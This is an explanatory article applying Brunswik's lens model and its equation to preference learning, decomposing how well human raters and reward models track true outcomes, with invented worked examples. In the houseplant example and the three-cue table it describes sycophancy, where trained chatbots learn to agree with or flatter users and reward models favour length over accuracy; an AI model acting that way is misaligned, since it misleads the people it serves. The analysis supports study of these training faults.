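# Applying Brunswik's lens model to human raters, reward models and true outcomes

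## What are the lens model and preference learning?

The lens model is a framework from psychology for studying how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Egon Brunswik developed it to explain visual perception, and later researchers applied it to the judgments of physicians, weather forecasters, investors and personnel staff. Preference learning trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on the choices people make between alternative responses. People comparing two chatbot answers are in much the same position as forecasters. They often cannot see whether an answer is correct or will help the person who asked, so they have to judge by visible features such as length, tone, detail and apparent confidence.

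### Judging what cannot be seen

Suppose a forecaster has to estimate tomorrow's temperature. That temperature is the *outcome* (psychologists call it the criterion), and nobody can observe it yet. The forecaster infers it from *cues*, which are observable but fallible features such as today's temperature and rainfall. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues set out the standard diagram in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, with the outcome on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the outcome to the cues and converge on the judgment, much as a convex lens gathers light to a point.

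Each line on the left shows a cue's *ecological validity*, which is how strongly the cue correlates with the outcome, and each line on the right shows *cue utilization*, which is how strongly the same cue correlates with the judgments. The arc joining the two ends shows *achievement*, the correlation between judgments and outcomes across many cases. In *Brunswik's original lens model*, Wolf (2005) quotes papers in which Brunswik explicitly rejects single hits or misses as a measure of correctness. The cues usually correlate with one another, so a judge who lacks one can often rely on another.

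"Ecological validity" has since acquired a second meaning. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* recounts how the psychologist Martin Orne adapted the term to describe whether experimental findings carry over outside the laboratory. Many readers will know only that use, but lens-model work keeps Brunswik's meaning, in which ecological validity is a property of a cue.

Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) describes one of his studies, in which a recorder stopped a university student at random moments in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. Her achievement, the correlation between her estimates and the true sizes, was about 0.99 over 93 such situations (on a logarithmic scale). It was this high partly because the objects varied so much in size, the largest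 being about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Her worst errors were still off by a factor of three or four. The size of the image on her eye cannot explain her success, because among objects larger than 10 centimetres it correlated at only 0.14 with true size, while her achievement was still 0.95.

She must have been allowing for distance, which also has to be inferred from cues. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student, used photographs from a popular magazine to check which features correlated with real distance in the scene. The correlation was about 0.6 for height in the picture, about 0.4 for the number of items lying between two objects, and about 0.2 for brightness. Brunswik called these values tentative because they came from 12 pictures. He used them to illustrate his general claim that a well-adjusted perceiver's cues should rank the same by influence on judgment as by ecological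 validity. He also expected exceptions, and thought social stereotypes were probably cases where people rely on a cue far more than its validity warrants.

*Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik* (Wolf, 2003) traces the image of the lens to Heider, an Austrian psychologist who used it before Brunswik. In a 1926 essay, Heider described how a lens collects the scattered rays that come from one point, and compared this with perception, which has to reunite the scattered effects of a single object. Brunswik published a provisional version of the model in 1934 and the full diagram in 1952, with a note crediting Heider's papers. He added experiment and measurement, which had not much interested Heider. In his notebooks, Heider complained that Brunswik treated cues as separate atoms and simply added them up. The complaint still applies when an analyst summarizes a judge by a list of weights.

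### Hammond's clinicians

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to apply the model outside perception, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). His 1955 paper drew on a study by his student Todd, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their results on the Rorschach test, where patients say what they see in inkblots. The outcome was the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's achievement was 0.47.

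The clinicians' achievement of 0.47 was moderate, but that figure alone does not distinguish poor information from poor use of information, both of which lower achievement. Hammond looked at both sides of the lens. He took the four Rorschach cues with the highest ecological validity and fitted one weighted sum of them to the IQ scores and a separate one to each clinician's estimates. The best weighted sum for IQ correlated with it at 0.479, so the typical clinician was already close to the best that a weighted sum of those cues could achieve. Median achievement rose to 0.64 when clinicians could also read what the patients had said. Some clinicians relied on cues with no validity, and others neglected valid ones.

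Hammond also tested how well the weighted sums predicted the clinicians' own estimates. He fitted each sum to one clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. He took this as evidence that clinicians combine cues in a roughly additive way, though much later he said that he had overemphasized this kind of formula and that the lens model doesn't require it.

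### From a choice to a score

Preference learning also centers on a statistical model that learns to predict a human's judgments. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what makes a response good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces the usual procedure for preference learning from robotics and other control tasks to OpenAI's InstructGPT.

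A developer starts with a collection of prompts, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?", and has a language model write two responses to each. Ideally the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently.

A *rater*, who is a hired worker or sometimes an ordinary user, reads two responses and chooses between them. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Before training, developers generally reduce the answer to which response won. As Lambert notes, both responses may be wrong, in which case the choice only records which one the rater found less bad.

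The developer next fits a *reward model* to the choices. This is usually a language model that has had further training so that it puts out a number, the score, for any prompt and response. To get from choices between pairs to a score for each response, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and *s* is the score of each, then

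$$P(\text{rater chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

In words, the chance that a rater chooses A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change A's chance, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

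Finally, the developer can use the score for reinforcement learning or selection. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In selection, which takes fewer resources, the language model writes several responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Some developers replace the human rater with a language model, partly to save money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known set of instructions for such a judge that resembles a list of cues. The judge should consider relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and should ignore the length and order of the responses.

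The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for correctness. The reward model learns to approximate human preferences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes these from the true reward, which nobody observes. The survey adds that when raters disagree, pooling their choices yields one score rather than a neutral human preference, and what that score represents depends on who did the rating and how the developer sampled and modelled the choices.

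### Where the chain can break

In lens-model terms, preference learning uses two judges in sequence. Raters judge responses from their cues, and the reward model then judges the same kind of responses after training on the raters' choices. The cues stand between these judgments and the outcome, such as whether the answer was correct or whether it helped. People dispute which of these outcomes should count. If a chatbot trained on the reward score is disappointing, the problem can be in three places, leaving aside anything that training itself may have caused.

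The raters may have weighted the wrong cues. Suppose a user writes that her houseplant has yellow leaves and soggy soil, and that she is sure it needs more water. One response warmly agrees, while the other tells her she is probably overwatering it. A rater who picks the agreeable response has chosen poorly despite having adequate information, like the clinicians who relied on invalid Rorschach scores. This tendency to reward agreement or flattery is called sycophancy, and Lambert counts it among the human failings that instructions to raters often do not cover.

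Alternatively, the raters may have chosen sensibly and the reward model may have learned the wrong criterion. Suppose raters prefer recipes that include every step. Complete recipes tend to be longer, so a reward model can fit most of the choices by scoring length. It will then rank a padded recipe with a missing oven temperature above a short, complete one, although the raters would have chosen the short one.

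In other cases the visible features carry too little information about the outcome. For example, two responses might give different times for the last train, 23:10 and 23:40, in equally clear and confident prose. A rater without a timetable can only guess which is right, however well he weights the features he sees, and a perfect model of the rater can only guess too.

It matters which of these has happened because each needs a different fix. Better instructions or better-trained raters might correct a preference for flattery. A reward model that has learned to favor longer answers needs different data, such as pairs in which the shorter recipe is the complete one. To check the train times, the rater needs a timetable.

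### What the agreement rate leaves out

The obvious check on a reward model is to set aside some of the raters' choices and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher. This rate is easy to compute from data the developer has already collected, but it cannot separate the three faults because it compares the reward model only with the raters, not with the outcome.

Agreement between raters and the reward model is high when both reward flattery. It is also high when raters fall back on polished prose because they can see nothing else to judge by, and the reward model scores polish too. Agreement can be high even when the reward model has copied the raters badly, which is the one fault the rate might be expected to reveal. For example, if the complete recipes in the test set are also the long ones, a model that scores length will agree with raters who care about completeness.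 A low rate is also ambiguous, because the reward model may have missed what the raters were doing, or the raters may have chosen so inconsistently between near-identical pairs that no model could have predicted them well.

In an invented example of 100 pairs, each pair has exactly one correct response. Raters choose the correct response in 60 pairs, and the reward model agrees with the raters in 80. If all 20 disagreements are on pairs the raters got wrong, the reward model is right in 80 pairs. If they are all on pairs the raters got right, it is right in only 40. An 80% agreement rate is therefore compatible with a reward model that is much more accurate than its raters or one that is less accurate than chance.

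Hammond's figures show the same gap. His formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the clinicians' judgments, but those judgments had a correlation of only 0.47 with IQ. Someone who saw only the first figure would have had no reason to suspect the second. Lambert makes a related complaint in *Lecture 8* of his course on the method, where he calls the preference accuracy that developers report on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". The accuracy is used to estimate the quality of the system trained on the reward, and that system's objective is already a substitute for what people want.

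Hammond encountered this limitation in a second study, by his student Herring, in which clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. The study had no objective outcome to compare with the judgments, so Hammond could examine how far a medic and a psychologist agreed and whether they used the cues alike, but he could not compute achievement or ecological validity. A developer who has only raters' choices and reward scores is in the same position. To tell the faults apart, the developer also needs a measured outcome for at least a sample of responses and a record of the cues in each. Todd's study had both kinds of data, and in 1964 Hammond and his colleagues published the lens model equation, which uses such data to break achievement into parts.

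## How does the lens model equation break down accuracy?

The lens model equation splits a judge's achievement into a part that the cues explain and a part that they don't. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published such a decomposition in 1964, and Tucker proposed an alternative formulation later that year. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, credit Tucker with the form below. Kaufmann and colleagues call the equation a diagnostic tool because each component belongs to the task or to the judge and can help explain poor accuracy.

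### From two regressions to one equation

Suppose a rater scores several hundred chatbot answers, and an analyst later finds out how much each answer helped the person who asked. The analyst has recorded a few cues for every answer, such as completeness, length and warmth. The outcome is $Y_e$ (*e* for environment), and the rater's score is $Y_s$ (*s* for subject, meaning the rater). The analyst standardizes both to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so their covariance equals their correlation, which is the rater's achievement, $r_a$.

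The analyst now fits two linear regressions, one predicting the outcome from the cues and the other predicting the rater's scores from the same cues. Each regression picks the cue weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible, and so divides its variable into a prediction (marked with a hat) and a residual:

$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

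Multiplying these out gives four covariances:

$$r_a = \text{cov}(\hat{Y}_e, \hat{Y}_s) + \text{cov}(\hat{Y}_e, \varepsilon_s) + \text{cov}(\varepsilon_e, \hat{Y}_s) + \text{cov}(\varepsilon_e, \varepsilon_s)$$

The two middle terms are zero. A least-squares residual does not correlate with any cue in the regression, because otherwise changing that cue's weight would reduce the error. Both predictions are weighted sums of those same cues, so neither correlates with either residual.

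A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let $R_e$ be the multiple correlation of the outcome with the cues, meaning the correlation between the outcome and its prediction. The prediction then has a variance of $R_e^2$ and the residual has the remaining $1 - R_e^2$. The same holds for the rater, with $R_s$. If *G* is the correlation between the two predictions and *C* the correlation between the two residuals, the result is

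$$r_a = G\,R_s\,R_e + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The lens model equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any data, provided that the analyst fits both regressions to the same cases and the same cues. It does not require the rater to think in weighted sums. Disputes about the equation concern what its terms mean.

### What a low value means

$R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome. When it is low, a weighted sum of the recorded cues is a poor predictor of which answers helped, and a rater who has only those cues and adds them up cannot have an achievement above $R_e$. Achievement can depend heavily on the task. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* lists a study in which the same four weather forecasters, two of them students, had an achievement of 0.96 for temperature but only 0.71 to 0.74 for rain and snow.

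$R_s$ is the rater's predictability. Psychologists usually call it consistency, because a rater who gives very different scores to similar answers will have a low value.

The matching index, *G*, measures how closely the predictions from the two sets of weights agree. A rater who rewards warmth when only completeness helps people will have a low *G*, no matter how consistently he applies his rule.

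*C*, the residual agreement, is high when the rater responds to valid information that the two weighted sums leave out. For example, she may recognize a drug interaction that the analyst never recorded as a cue. A *C* of zero isn't necessarily a fault, since the cues may have covered everything useful.

The following invented raters all have the same achievement, with *C* at zero.

| Rater | *G* | $R_e$ | $R_s$ | Achievement | Main fault |
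|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 | Weights the wrong cues |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | Applies good weights erratically |
| Dina | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | Has uninformative cues |

Perfect weights would raise Ana's achievement to 0.81, but Dina's only to 0.45. Dina needs better information, such as the timetable in the earlier example of the last train. Ben's weights are already nearly right, and he might do better if he scored each answer several times and averaged the scores.

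The second term of the equation usually adds little, because it multiplies *C* by two fractions. If $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 0.8, each fraction is 0.6 and their product is 0.36, so even a *C* of 0.5 would raise achievement by only 0.18.

### What judges typically score

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens-model statistics from 78 works dating from 1954 to 2006. Their 2007 working paper covers almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task environments, each a judgment task under particular conditions. On average, an environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each. The version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The figures below come from the working paper.

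Mean achievement was 0.55. The means for the components were 0.81 for *G*, 0.80 for $R_s$, 0.79 for $R_e$ and 0.05 for *C*. The low mean for *C* is partly an assumption, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experimental papers that did not report it. They thought this was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data.

Across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with the judges' side of the equation (0.77 with *G* and 0.52 with $R_s$) than with $R_e$ (0.40). Matching, *G*, averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, which included all 48 field studies. A chatbot's answer has far more than three visible features, so 0.71 is the better guide to the matching one might expect of raters.

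The headline average may also be too high for raters, because most of these environments let judges practice over several blocks of trials. Achievement averaged 0.60 in those environments and 0.44 in the 67 without such practice. A rater who never learns how an answer turned out is closer to the judges without practice.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies with feedback or learning for this reason. It analyzed 31 studies with 49 tasks and found a mean achievement of 0.39 before correcting for measurement error, close to Karelaia and Hogarth's 0.44.

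Kaufmann and colleagues then tried to estimate what the values would be without flaws in the studies' design. The main flaw is measurement error. If a physician rates the same patient's severity somewhat differently the second time, or if a person's IQ score changes somewhat on a second test, the observed correlation between ratings and test scores is lower than the correlation between the quantities they measure. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Many studies had not reported a reliability, so Kaufmann and colleagues often had to supply one. They took 0.73 from an earlier review for medical judgments and assumed 0.90 for education and psychology. They did not correct objective outcomes, such as arterial X-ray results.

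| Environments or tasks | Achievement | *G* | $R_s$ | $R_e$ | *G*·$R_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 environments, 2007 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 67 environments without practice, 2007 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Up to 49 tasks, before correction, 2013 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Up to 49 tasks, after correction, 2013 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

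Unlike the uncorrected figures, the corrected ones estimate how well judges would do if their judgments and the outcome measures were free of random error. The correction is useful for *G*, where we are interested in the weights. It makes less sense for $R_s$, because it removes the judge's unreliability, which is one of the things $R_s$ is supposed to measure.

The averages also combine fields with very different results. Uncorrected achievement was 0.50 in business and 0.40 in medicine, but 0.22 in psychology, where several of the tasks involved predicting violence. *G* in psychology was only 0.38, and it was 0.17 for the experts among those judges, though that last figure comes from four tasks.

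### Replacing judges with models of themselves

The last column of the table concerns a practical use of the equation. After fitting a weighted sum to a judge's past judgments, an analyst can use the sum in place of the judge. Psychologists call this sum a *bootstrapping model* (unrelated to bootstrap resampling in statistics). It is often more accurate than the judge, even though it is fitted only to the judge's judgments and not to outcomes.

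The model's accuracy is the correlation between $\hat{Y}_s$ and the real outcome. The residual of the outcome does not correlate with any weighted sum of the cues, so the covariance of $\hat{Y}_s$ with the outcome is $G R_e R_s$. Dividing by the model's standard deviation, $R_s$, leaves $G R_e$. Setting $R_s$ to 1 in the full equation gives the same result, as if the judge applied his average weights to every case without tiredness or changes of mind.

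The replacement has a cost, because the model loses whatever valid knowledge *C* represents. A judge beats his own model only if

$$C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \;>\; G R_e (1-R_s)$$

With Karelaia and Hogarth's mean values, *C* would have to exceed about 0.35 for judges to be more accurate than their models, but its mean was 0.05. The models therefore had a higher average accuracy, 0.64 compared with the judges' 0.55, because removing the judges' noise improved accuracy more than discarding their insight reduced it. For experts, whose mean *C* was 0.17, the models' advantage was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices.

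*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks from 35 studies without feedback. Models were more accurate than judges in 42 of the tasks, by 0.07 on average. Two of the studies asked judges to estimate IQ from the Rorschach test and had opposite results. The models were more accurate than Hammond's clinicians by 0.05, but the clinicians and students in Grebstein's 1963 study were more accurate than their own models by 0.14 to 0.19.

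Kaufmann and Wittmann also sorted the tasks by type of outcome. The gain was 0.08 for objective outcomes such as the actual temperature, 0.07 for test scores and 0.03 for subjective outcomes such as another physician's opinion. They conclude that bootstrapping works especially well with an objective outcome. The data only weakly support this, because just four tasks had a subjective outcome and the 95% confidence interval for those ran from −0.19 to 0.25, which includes the other two estimates. The result therefore provides very little evidence about AI training, where the outcome is often somebody's opinion of an answer.

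Both of these meta-analyses also give a much larger gain of 0.23 after correction for measurement error. That number is too high because it is the difference between the models' corrected accuracy of 0.62 and the judges' uncorrected accuracy of 0.39. The gain is 0.17 when the judges' accuracy is also corrected, to 0.45.

A more general problem is that most of these estimates fit and assess the weights on the same cases. Regression always fits some accidental patterns, and it fits more of them when there are many cues. One study of insurance managers in the 2016 collection used up to 64 cues and 200 applicant profiles. Regressing random numbers on 64 cues over 200 cases would typically give a multiple correlation of around 0.57. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that only new cases can really test a bootstrapping model.

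### Why different weights can match

*G* compares predictions, and two quite different sets of weights can lead to similar predictions. If $b_{e,j}$ and $b_{s,k}$ are the weights in the two regressions and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between cues *j* and *k*, with all cues in standard units, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k b_{e,j}\, b_{s,k}\, r_{jk}}{R_e R_s}$$

*G* depends partly on the correlations between cues. In the earlier recipe example, suppose that only completeness affects whether the dish succeeds and that a rater looks only at length. If the two cues correlate at 0.9, *G* is also 0.9, and the analyst may conclude that the rater knows what matters.

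*Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) restates the linear lens model in matrix form and derives new results about matching. Karelaia and Hogarth describe Castellan's work, including a 1992 paper, as an illuminating critique of *G*, which mathematical constraints make harder to interpret. They see little sign of this problem in their own data, where *G* was lower when cues correlated strongly (0.76) than when they did not correlate at all (0.89).

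They also explain why their data might not reveal it. Most of their environments had only two or three cues, and many experimenters had deliberately made the cues independent. Only 25 environments had strongly correlated cues. The reply is therefore reassuring about the studies they collected, but it offers little reassurance about written answers, where length, detail and formatting tend to increase together.

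Even when cues are independent, a judge can reach a high *G* without weighting them correctly. If the correct weights for three cues are in the proportion 3:2:1 and a judge weights them equally, *G* is still 0.93. Karelaia and Hogarth cite Dawes and Corrigan's *Linear models in decision making* (1974) for the view that equal weights are generally a good default. The median *G* of 0.91 that Karelaia and Hogarth report may therefore mean that the typical judge knew which cues mattered and in which direction, but not their relative importance.

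An analyst can also look at the individual weights, but these can be unstable. When two cues nearly duplicate each other, the regression has little basis for separating their effects, so changing a few cases can shift most of the weight from one cue to the other while *G* barely changes. Reporting the cue correlations alongside *G* and the weights at least lets readers see when the weights might be unstable for this reason. Kaufmann and colleagues' overview of the lens model adds that if a judge combines cues in a non-additive way, it may be impossible to assess the importance of a single cue.

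### What the residuals contain

*C* rises for two reasons that the equation cannot separate. The analyst may have omitted a cue that the judge uses and that predicts the outcome. Or the judge may use the recorded cues in a valid way that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, extra length may help up to a page and hurt after that, and the rater may know this.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *C* averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter gave them the values. They think judges in the first group were relying on information that the investigators had not included.

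To check for nonlinear use of the cues, an analyst can add curved terms or combinations of cues to both regressions. If *C* falls, the judge was probably using the recorded cues nonlinearly. If *C* stays high, an omitted cue is more likely, although the added terms may have missed the relevant nonlinearity.

$R_s$ has a similar but more often overlooked ambiguity. Suppose a rater always marks down answers that contain an exclamation mark, and nobody has recorded exclamation marks. She is perfectly consistent, but her $R_s$ falls because the recorded cues can't predict her scores. Karelaia and Hogarth call this term "response consistency" in their text and "response linearity" in their diagram, and only the second name is strictly accurate. To measure true inconsistency, researchers have to show judges the same case twice. Levi did this in a study of nine physicians estimating the probability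 of heart disease, with 280 patient cases and 60 repeats.

Brunswik expected people to substitute one cue for another as circumstances change. He thought this central, but fixed weights leave it out. For example, a rater might judge a legal answer by its references and a recipe by its steps. A regression over both kinds of answer gives only one average weight for each cue. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this substitution, and they call for one that does.

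Judges may also not see what the analyst has recorded. The Brunswik Society (2022) describes work by Broomell on people who estimate the average temperature of a US state from the weather where they live. Nearby temperatures are similar, which raises people's confidence without making their estimates more reliable. A rater who reads only the opening of a long answer is in a similar situation.

The derivation above no longer works if the analyst gives each regression the cues that apply to it. A residual from one set of cues can correlate with a prediction from another, so the two middle terms may not be zero. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (1976) extends the equation to judges who rely on different cues, and a related extension can add a reward model as a third party.

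### Errors that a correlation ignores

Achievement is a correlation, and linear bias has no effect on a correlation, according to EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a training page for weather forecasters. A forecaster whose forecasts are always five degrees too warm can have an achievement of 1. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, therefore treats bias, association and accuracy as separate properties of a forecast.

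To count such errors, one can compare a forecaster's mean squared error with that of someone who always forecasts the average outcome. The proportional improvement is called skill. If $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, a little algebra gives

$$\text{skill} = r_a^2 - \left(r_a - \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_e}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_s - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}\right)^2$$

The second term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. If temperatures have a standard deviation of five degrees, the forecaster who is always five degrees too warm has a skill of zero despite a perfect correlation.

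Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, combined this kind of analysis with the lens model. Two of their seven components are the penalties just described, which they call conditional and unconditional bias. The other five refine the terms of the lens model: how predictable the environment is, how well the forecaster matches the environment, how faithfully the information system conveys the facts, how reliably the forecaster takes in the information, and how reliably the forecaster processes it. Estimating seven components requires more data than estimating four, including repeated judgments and some independent check on the cues.

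Errors of level matter when someone reads a score as an estimate, such as the probability that an answer is correct, but not when the score is used only to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

Correlation also treats errors in both directions alike. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens model equation in effect penalizes squared errors symmetrically, which may be wrong for some tasks, particularly outside the laboratory. A rater who overrates a medical answer that tells someone to ignore chest pain makes a worse mistake than one who underrates a sound answer by the same amount.

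## How does the equation extend to raters, a reward model and an outcome?

Preference learning has two judges, the raters and the reward model, so an analyst can apply the lens model equation to three pairs: raters and outcome, reward model and raters, and reward model and outcome. The analyst needs the raters' scores (*H*), the reward model's scores (*M*), a measured outcome (*O*) and a record of the cues, all for the same responses.

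### Three equations over one set of cues

The analyst fits one regression each for *O*, *H* and *M*, always on the same cues. The derivation in the previous section then holds for every pair:

$$r_{HO} = G_{HO}\,R_H R_O + C_{HO}\sqrt{1-R_H^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_O^2}$$

$$r_{MH} = G_{MH}\,R_M R_H + C_{MH}\sqrt{1-R_M^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_H^2}$$

$$r_{MO} = G_{MO}\,R_M R_O + C_{MO}\sqrt{1-R_M^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_O^2}$$

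Here $r_{HO}$ is the raters' achievement and $r_{MO}$ is the reward model's. The correlation between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgments, $r_{MH}$, is the reward model's *fidelity*. Each *R* belongs to a single variable, so it appears in two equations, while each *G* and *C* belongs to a pair of variables.

The second equation uses the raters' judgments as the criterion, where the outcome would normally go. They are the obvious criterion for a reward model, and psychologists have used other people's judgments in this way since the 1960s. Karelaia and Hogarth mention research on resolving conflicts, including a 1966 paper by Hammond, Wilkins and Todd, in which one person's judgments are compared with those of other people.

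The two judges may not have the same information. A rater may see a formatted table where the reward model receives its raw markup, and a rater may skip the end of a long answer. The simplest remedy is to put every cue into all three regressions. A cue that a judge ignores will have an estimated weight close to zero in that judge's regression. An analyst who wants separate lists of cues needs the more general equation that Stewart derived for that purpose.

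When raters choose between two responses instead of scoring them, the analyst can work with differences, such as how much longer the first response is, how much higher its reward score is, and how much more it helped. The choice becomes a variable with the value 1 or −1. The equations still hold, but a choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength. If the preferences and cues are roughly normally distributed, losing the strength lowers every correlation with *H* by about a fifth and leaves *G* unchanged.

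### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has measured three cues in several thousand chatbot answers: accuracy (the share of an answer's claims that a quick search confirms), length, and agreement with the user's stated opinion. The outcome is how far each answer solved the user's problem. The cues are uncorrelated, and all variables have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The regressions give these weights.

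| Cue | Outcome (*O*) | Raters (*H*) | Reward model (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Length | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Agreement with the user | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Predictability, *R* | 0.632 | 0.583 | 0.735 |

Accuracy helps users, length makes no difference, and agreement harms them slightly. The raters reward all three, and the reward model has learned their preference for length but gives it twice the weight. The weight on agreement is at least plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after researchers control for truthfulness, and argues that a reward model can learn this as a general rule.

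When the cues are uncorrelated, $R^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, so for the outcome it is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and $R_O$ is 0.632. The covariance of two predictions is the sum of the products of their weights. For raters and outcome, that is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.18, and dividing by $R_H R_O$ gives a $G_{HO}$ of 0.49. The example also sets every *C* to zero, meaning that the parts of the variables the cues don't explain are unrelated to each other. The covariance of two predictions therefore equals the full correlation between the two variables.

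| Pair | Matching, *G* | Correlation, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and outcome | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Reward model and raters | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Reward model and outcome | 0.26 | 0.12 |

If the variables are normally distributed, these correlations mean that the reward model will pick the more helpful of two random answers about 54% of the time, and the raters will do so about 56% of the time. The best weighting of the same three cues would do so 72% of the time.

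A developer without outcome data would see only the middle row of the table. The match of 0.91 with the raters would look excellent, and the fidelity of 0.39 would look like the result of noisy ratings. The developer could not tell from either figure that the reward model weights the cues much worse than the raters do.

### Noise in people and gaps in the cue list

The cues explain 34% of the variance in the raters' scores and 54% in the reward model's. The unexplained variance comes from different sources in the two cases, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the difference in their consistency.

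Part of the raters' unexplained variance is noise, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that its amount depends on the person, the number of cues and the uncertainty of the task. A reward model of the usual kind gives the same answer to the same prompt the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its $R_M$ can therefore fall below 1 only because it responds to something the analyst has not measured, or because it uses the measured cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot express. (A language model that writes out a verdict can vary from one run to the next, although *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports that language models are often more consistent than people when they label data.)

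The analyst can know $R_M$ in advance for some reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes rewards built from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as correctness and relevance. In the simplest version, an evaluator, typically another language model, marks the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. If the analyst uses those marks as the cues, $R_M$ is exactly 1 and there are no weights to estimate, so only the marks can be in doubt.

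Suppose the developer in the example estimates the raters' noise by showing them some answers twice, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. About 60% of the variance in their scores is then stable. The cues account for 34%, which leaves 26% for unmeasured or nonlinear influences and 40% for noise. A reward model could in principle learn to reproduce the 26% but not the noise, so its fidelity cannot exceed the square root of 0.60, or 0.77. The observed 0.39 is about half that maximum.

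Pooling raters creates another source of unexplained variance. If half of the raters gave agreement a weight of 0.6 and the other half gave it none, the average would still be 0.3, and their consistent disagreement would look like random error in a single regression over all raters. Fitting a separate regression to each rater reveals such groups, if each rater has scored enough answers.

The same can happen within one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift systematically with a rater's state during the work. A rater who starts to favor short answers late in a session would have a low $R_H$ for the whole session despite following a definite rule at each point in it. Adding time of day or position in the session to the regression, and its interaction with length, would test for this.

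Asking raters how they decide is a poor substitute for estimating the weights from their judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies judgment analysis to the way people reward AI responses, points out that reported weights can differ from estimated ones because people lack insight into their own judgments, because they judge inconsistently, or because the analyst's cues don't match the qualities they have in mind.

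### Where the accuracy goes

The three equations let us trace the loss of accuracy from the cues to the reward score. The figure for each stage below is the correlation with the outcome.

| Stage | Formula | Correlation with outcome | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the cues | $R_O$ | 0.632 | |
| Raters' weights, without noise | $G_{HO}R_O$ | 0.309 | 0.32 |
| Reward model's weights, without its unexplained part | $G_{MO}R_O$ | 0.163 | 0.15 |
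| Actual reward score | $G_{MO}R_O R_M$ | 0.120 | 0.04 |

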